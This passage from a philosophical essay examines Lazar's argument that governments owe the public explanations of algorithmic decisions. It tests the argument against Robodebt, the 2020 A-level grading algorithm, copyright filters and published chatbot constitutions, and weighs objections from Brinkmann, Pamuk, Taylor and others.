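The designers also made value judgements that no output would reveal. For example, they left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, which saved money.

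Robodebt is also good evidence for Lazar's view that explanations are owed first to the community. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because an average could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averages for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The right to contest a decision helped the people who used it but did not stop the scheme.

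Publicity did not stop the scheme quickly either. By January 2017 newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and a national welfare organisation had told the minister what was wrong with averaging, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. People who understand how they are governed still need some way to make the government end a scheme like this one.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments which automate decisions explain the process in plain language on their websites and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. This is a practical version of Lazar's standard, in which citizens get an account they can follow and experts can check whether it is true. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, which now runs the welfare system, says the government accepted all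 the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

### Copyright filters and chatbots

Copyright enforcement shows how a chain of authorisation can break when a company governs. Suppose a teacher posts a film clip that the law allows her to use, and a platform's filter blocks it. The company authorised the engineer who chose how closely a clip must match a copyrighted film to be blocked. But the chain stops there, because the legislature gave platforms a reason to block pirated material and did not authorise anyone to block lawful clips.

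Without an explanation of the filter, nobody can tell whether it makes occasional errors in applying the law or has in effect replaced the law with a stricter one. Legislators don't know where each company has drawn the line, which weakens the argument that they know filters make mistakes and have tacitly accepted this.

In 2023, Lazar also applied the demand for clear rules to chatbots. When GPT-4 refused a request, users could not tell which part of the system was responsible, and refusals corresponded only loosely to OpenAI's vague terms of service. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish a "constitution", a list of principles for its model Claude, but objected that nobody could see how Claude applied them.

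Both companies have since published more about how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. These documents partly meet the first demand in the table. But Lazar's objection still applies, because users can learn from a published rule what the company intends, but not whether that rule was the reason for a particular refusal.

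### Accuracy, double standards and gaming

Many people think that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. In 2019, Alex John London argued this about medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would favour a wise dictator over a legitimate government. He also argues that medicine is special because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover.

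These conditions are often missing when officials use software to govern. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. This is a good reply for bail, but some government systems are easier to test. A tax authority could audit a random sample of returns to see how well its software detects fraud. In such cases Lazar has to rely more on trust and aligned interests, and on his view that legitimacy matters in itself. Robodebt also shows that governments need not choose between accuracy and explanation, since an honest account of its method would have exposed the errors.

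John Zerilli and co-authors asked in 2019 whether people hold algorithms to a double standard, given that human decisions are opaque too. Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too bleak. His more important reply, which is similar to Maclure's, is that an institution can explain its decisions without reading anyone's mind.

This deals with most of the table, but the demand for right reasons still looks stricter for machines. A judge can satisfy it with a written rationale that may not match her thinking, while a model's operators have to show which features produced the result. Perhaps the difference is fair, because a model is easier to test. Its operators can rerun the same case many times, changing one fact each time, which no one can do with a judge.

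The remaining objection is that people could use explanations to game the system. If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranked pages, they would manipulate the ranking. Lazar accepts that this risk can outweigh the demand for explanation. But he thinks the objection applies mainly to explanations for decision subjects, who could use them to change their behaviour. The community can receive its explanation through representatives. For example, an army that uses AI against an enemy should explain its decisions in a secure setting to the elected representatives of the people it protects, but not to the enemy.

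This seems right for armies, though it weakens the standard, because citizens could no longer judge the system themselves, only whether to trust those who had seen the explanation. Robodebt shows how that can go wrong. The Ombudsman was not an elected representative, but he was investigating on the public's behalf when officials misled him about the legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics, according to barnoldlaw's extracts from the inquiry.

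Secrecy can also be narrower than Lazar's reply suggests. A tax authority might hide the exact score that triggers an audit but publish the kinds of data it uses and the error rate. It is also unclear who the representatives would be for a global search engine, since, as Lazar points out, many of a platform's users have not authorised the state that regulates it.

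## Critics of the argument, 2023–2026

### Legitimacy that nobody can detect

In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2023) rejects the idea behind Lazar's publicity requirement, though he does not mention Lazar. Brinkmann thinks a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even if people of average mental capacities have no feasible way of knowing which.

Brinkmann has two arguments against making knowability a condition of legitimacy, but he begins with a case that seems to count against him. A state conscripts a man called Anthony to fight in a just war, but only the top politicians and diplomats know the reasons that make it just. Brinkmann admits that this is troubling.

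His "direct argument" is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that ordinary people sometimes cannot detect such injustice. He illustrates how injustice can stay hidden with Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. Smith's tutors criticise him more than his classmates and help him less, and he eventually drops out. The tutors, the dean and perhaps even Smith conclude that he lacked ability. On a larger scale, some members of societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to see that their societies were unjust, and we may be no better placed to judge our own.

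The indirect argument is that legitimacy cannot depend on what people are able to know, which depends partly on their place in society. If schools, newspapers and employers all teach that an unjust economic order is fair, some people will be unable even to imagine objecting to it. We still want to be able to criticize that order as illegitimate.

Both arguments are mainly about hidden illegitimacy, and Lazar can accept that illegitimacy may be hidden. He says that if a government is legitimate, competent citizens can find out that it is. This does not imply that they can also find out when a government is illegitimate. Smith's college could wrong him without anyone noticing, and the publicity requirement would still be true. The requirement also does not protect bad governments from criticism, because failing it counts against a government, while meeting it is never enough to make one legitimate.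 Lazar goes too far when he writes that a community which cannot determine whether it is governed legitimately already has its answer. The people at Smith's college do not have the answer, because they wrongly believe they can see that they are governed legitimately.

The case of Smith raises a less direct problem. A second college might treat students like him fairly and have a dean just as confident as the first. If the first dean cannot detect unfairness, the second may not be able to rule it out. The fair college, and most other institutions, might then fail Lazar's test merely because unfair ones can look the same from inside.

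Lazar could reply that the colleges would look different to someone who collected the right evidence, for example by having other tutors mark the same essays with the names removed. Brinkmann accepts that some injustices can be discovered only through serious statistical work. He objects to counting such work as feasible for ordinary people, because legitimacy could then no longer guide their actions or help a government win their moral support. But Lazar's case for publicity depends on neither function, so he can allow citizens to rely on investigators. He cannot, however, count as competent only those people who would have noticed the injustice, since that would assume the conclusion.

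Lazar and Brinkmann disagree more sharply about whether a government can be legitimate when some people cannot know that it is. Brinkmann imagines a radical feminist government that has a right to obedience even from sexists who are unable to recognise that right. The example does not quite test Lazar's view, which requires that citizens be able to check procedures and authorisation, not that they share the government's values. The sexists can find out that the government won an election and kept within its powers, if it did. If it seized power, Lazar would say that it lacks authority regardless of what anyone knows.

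A better test is a government that, like the litter constables, was authorised but can no longer prove it. Brinkmann thinks people can be subject to an authority they don't know about. He suspects that anyone who denies this relies on a general theory that our duties depend on what we can know. Lazar doesn't need that theory, because his claim is only about equality and authority, which he thinks consist partly in how people understand their relations to one another.

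The example of the fair college makes that claim hard to accept in full. If the college refuses to reveal its marking criteria or let anyone compare marks, Smith has a complaint against it, but surely a smaller one than he has against the college that discriminated against him.

Lazar could accept this by softening the publicity requirement. But Brinkmann warns that replacing a strict demand for transparency with a demand for as much transparency as possible turns a limit into a goal, which one then has to balance against other goals. The change still seems worth making, although Lazar would have to admit that ordinary goals, not just extremely valuable ones, can sometimes compete with the demand for explanation.

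### The A-level algorithm

In *Beyond Transparency* (*Journal of Politics*, October 2025), Pamuk agrees that governments must explain their algorithms to the public. She disagrees with Lazar, whom she names, about what governments should explain and by what standards the public should judge them. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between forensic and agent-centred accountability. Forensic accountability means measuring conduct against norms fixed in advance, as a court does. Agent-centred accountability means that someone who acts on other people's behalf must answer to those people, by standards they choose.

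Pamuk calls Lazar's account forensic because it checks power against set procedures, such as clear rules, non-discrimination and proper authorisation. She thinks this is adequate for an office that only applies existing law to individual cases. But a machine-learning system, she argues, makes new rules that benefit some groups and burden others, so a government should have to defend it as it would defend a new budget.

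The label "forensic accountability" only partly fits Lazar's duty. Pamuk is right that Lazar lists the standards in advance, but Lazar's duty is owed to the community that authorises those in power, whereas forensic accountability in Waldron's sense is not owed to anyone in particular.

Pamuk's main example is the algorithm that the British government used to award A-level grades in 2020, after it cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. These grades largely decide who gets into which university. She notes that the algorithm did not use machine learning, but this does not affect her point. It combined each school's past results with its teachers' ranking of the current students. Suppose, to simplify, that 5% of physics students at a large state school had earned the top grade in earlier years. If 100 students took physics in 2020, the five whom their teachers ranked highest would get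 that grade. If ten deserved it, the other five would miss out, however well they had worked.

Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest drops. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep averages close to earlier years. People could now connect the results to particular decisions and the officials who made them. They protested, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

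Pamuk says the algorithm met all of Lazar's criteria. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religion as the law defines these categories. The public condemned it for a political reason: it once again favoured private schools.

But Lazar's criteria are stricter than Pamuk suggests. He asks whether a system distinguishes between people on morally irrelevant grounds, not just illegal ones. Under this algorithm, two students who would have done equally well in the exam could receive different grades because earlier students at one of their schools had done worse. He also asks whether a decision is based on appropriate evidence and made for the right reasons, and other people's old results are doubtful evidence of what a student has learned. So the algorithm arguably fails several of his tests. Pamuk could answer that whether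 a school's record is relevant is itself a political question. It is, but the criteria could still be right even if citizens need political judgement to apply them.

Lazar could also reply that a system can pass the "how" and "who" tests and still fail the "what" test. He never claims that fair procedures and an elected government are enough to make a policy good, so citizens can reject the algorithm for what it did to state schools without contradicting his theory.

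This reply has a drawback, because the publicity requirement covers only legitimacy and authority. If the algorithm's fault lay in its results, Lazar's argument does not by itself oblige anyone to explain those results to the public. He wants officials to reveal the value judgements in a system's design, which would include the decision to put stable averages ahead of accuracy for individual students. But unlike Pamuk, he does not ask for an account of which groups gain and which lose. The A-level case is good evidence that the public needs such an account.

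### Justification and explanation

Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification", which sounds like something Lazar rejects. Lazar distinguishes merely justifying an act, by showing why it was permissible, from explaining how and why it came about. For example, the government might have defended the A-level grades by saying only that national results matched those of previous years. A lottery could have produced the same national results, so this defence would not have explained how students got their grades.

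Lazar argues that a mere justification addresses only the "what" question. He also points out that the public needs explanations of unjustified decisions, perhaps more than of any others. Pamuk can agree, since she asks officials to say what they chose, why, and who was responsible, and expects the public to reject some of their answers. In Lazar's terms, these officials would be giving, or at least attempting, a justifying explanation, which covers both how an act came about and why it was permissible.

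Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, are further from Lazar's position. They argue that an algorithm should enable people to understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves the goals of transparency better than transparency itself. That understanding might be enough for a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. But a community could know that every decision was correct and still not know who had chosen the system or by what right.

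Pamuk also complains that accounts like Lazar's neglect what makes an explanation good. This is unfair to the 2024 chapter, much of which is about that question. She is more convincing when she argues that an explanation can help people while giving the state more control over their lives. Suppose an algorithm rates a child as being at risk, and officials tell the parents that they can keep the child if they stop drinking or move house. The parents now know what to do, but they cannot check the advice and have little choice but to follow it.

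Publishing technical details can leave the public dependent on experts. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county has been unusually open about its data and methods and has commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased or biased against the poor. Pamuk says officials have never publicly justified the choices and trade-offs behind its design.

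This is a hard case for Lazar as well. If the experts cannot agree on whether the tool treats like cases alike, his competent citizen can hardly determine it. The county fails the publicity requirement, despite its openness, if she must be able to reach the right verdict, but it comes much closer to passing if she only has to have what she needs for an informed judgement. The second standard is more realistic but weaker than the one he states.

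In practice, Lazar and Pamuk would ask officials for much the same information. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. Pamuk would ask how the developers defined "terrorist", whose posts they used to train the system, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real supporter. Lazar's headings of rules, evidence and value judgements already cover these questions. She would also ask how the policy affects students from different countries, which goes beyond Lazar's headings because a system can treat like cases alike and still harm one group far more than others.

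They still differ over whether officials must defend their choices in public, for example at hearings, or only disclose them, but this may be a difference of emphasis. Lazar writes that it is probably more important for officials' reasons to be on the public record, where people can object to them, than for them to be reasons nobody could reasonably reject.

### Doubts about a right to explanation

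Some critics deny that people have a general right to an explanation, but not all of their arguments affect a duty owed to the public. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases the individual's right on an interest in informed self-advocacy. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is accurate and other people can check it. But in some decisions, the criteria emerge only during the process. A panel hiring a researcher, for instance, may not know what it values most until it has met the candidates. It might choose worse if it had to use criteria that outsiders could check.

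Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust sometimes require a full one. Lazar can accept this, because he does not rely on self-advocacy, and legality and fairness are close to his grounds. He also wants those who govern to follow rules that people know in advance, so he already has a reason to object when officials make up criteria as they go.

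Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, discusses Lazar, citing his 2022 draft. She treats publicity as one of several reasons to want explanations, along with fairness, autonomy and the prevention of social harm. On her account, we can explain a decision by identifying what made a difference to it, in as much detail as the inquirer's purpose requires. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. If she wants to know whether this is fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. A long loan history might show that people use credit responsibly, or only that they are well off.

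Taylor doubts that opaque systems can reliably provide the explanations Lazar calls for. She also thinks asking software for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Even if explanations were available, she argues, a right to them would require institutions to reveal far more than anyone ever demanded of human bank managers. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it works.

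Taylor's doubts about opaque models affect only a small part of what Lazar asks for, because he wants the reasons of the people who designed and authorised the system more than an explanation of the software. Taylor anticipates this and replies that organisations often keep their reasons secret too. But she accepts that we could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. She advises people on what to do while secrecy lasts, whereas Lazar argues that those who govern have a duty to end it. He also makes the burden smaller by applying the duty only to high-stakes governing power.

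Taylor also mentions the British exam grades, which show both the value and the limits of looking at outcomes. People could see from the results alone that students at some schools had lost more than students at others. But a lower grade than expected is not necessarily unfair, because teachers might have been too generous. To judge whether the government had wronged the students, people had to know how it had calculated the grades. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy. Good outcomes also don't prove that the people using a system had any right to use it.

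There may be less need to choose between outcome-based and procedural demands than she supposes. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that officials and companies can satisfy both, even in high-risk decisions, if AI supports human decision-makers rather than largely replacing them. People could then explain the decision even though an opaque system had helped them make it.

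The broadest challenge comes from Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), who in *No right to an explanation* reject a right to explanations, whether of whole systems or of single decisions. Both are affiliates of MINT Research, Lazar's research group. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

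They also object that people demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. This is no problem for Lazar, because his standard applies to every kind of governing power. A government that closed schools based on an epidemiological model would owe the public an account of its evidence, its value judgements and who made the decision, but it would not have to teach everyone epidemiology.

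Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that there are better ways to get what people want is more serious. A government could owe the public an explanation even if no individual had a right to demand one, but if something else works better, that duty also loses much of its point. Robodebt partly supports their claim. An auditor who compared its debts with ones that staff had calculated by hand would have found the errors without any explanation of the software. But this would not have shown that ministers had approved the scheme on the basis of a misleading proposal.

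Lazar could also reply that if understanding how one is governed is part of being an equal, an auditor's report that everything is in order cannot replace an explanation. But if this understanding is only one part of being an equal, as the case of the secretive but fair college suggests, a government might sometimes be justified in relying on a trustworthy auditor when a public explanation would have serious drawbacks.
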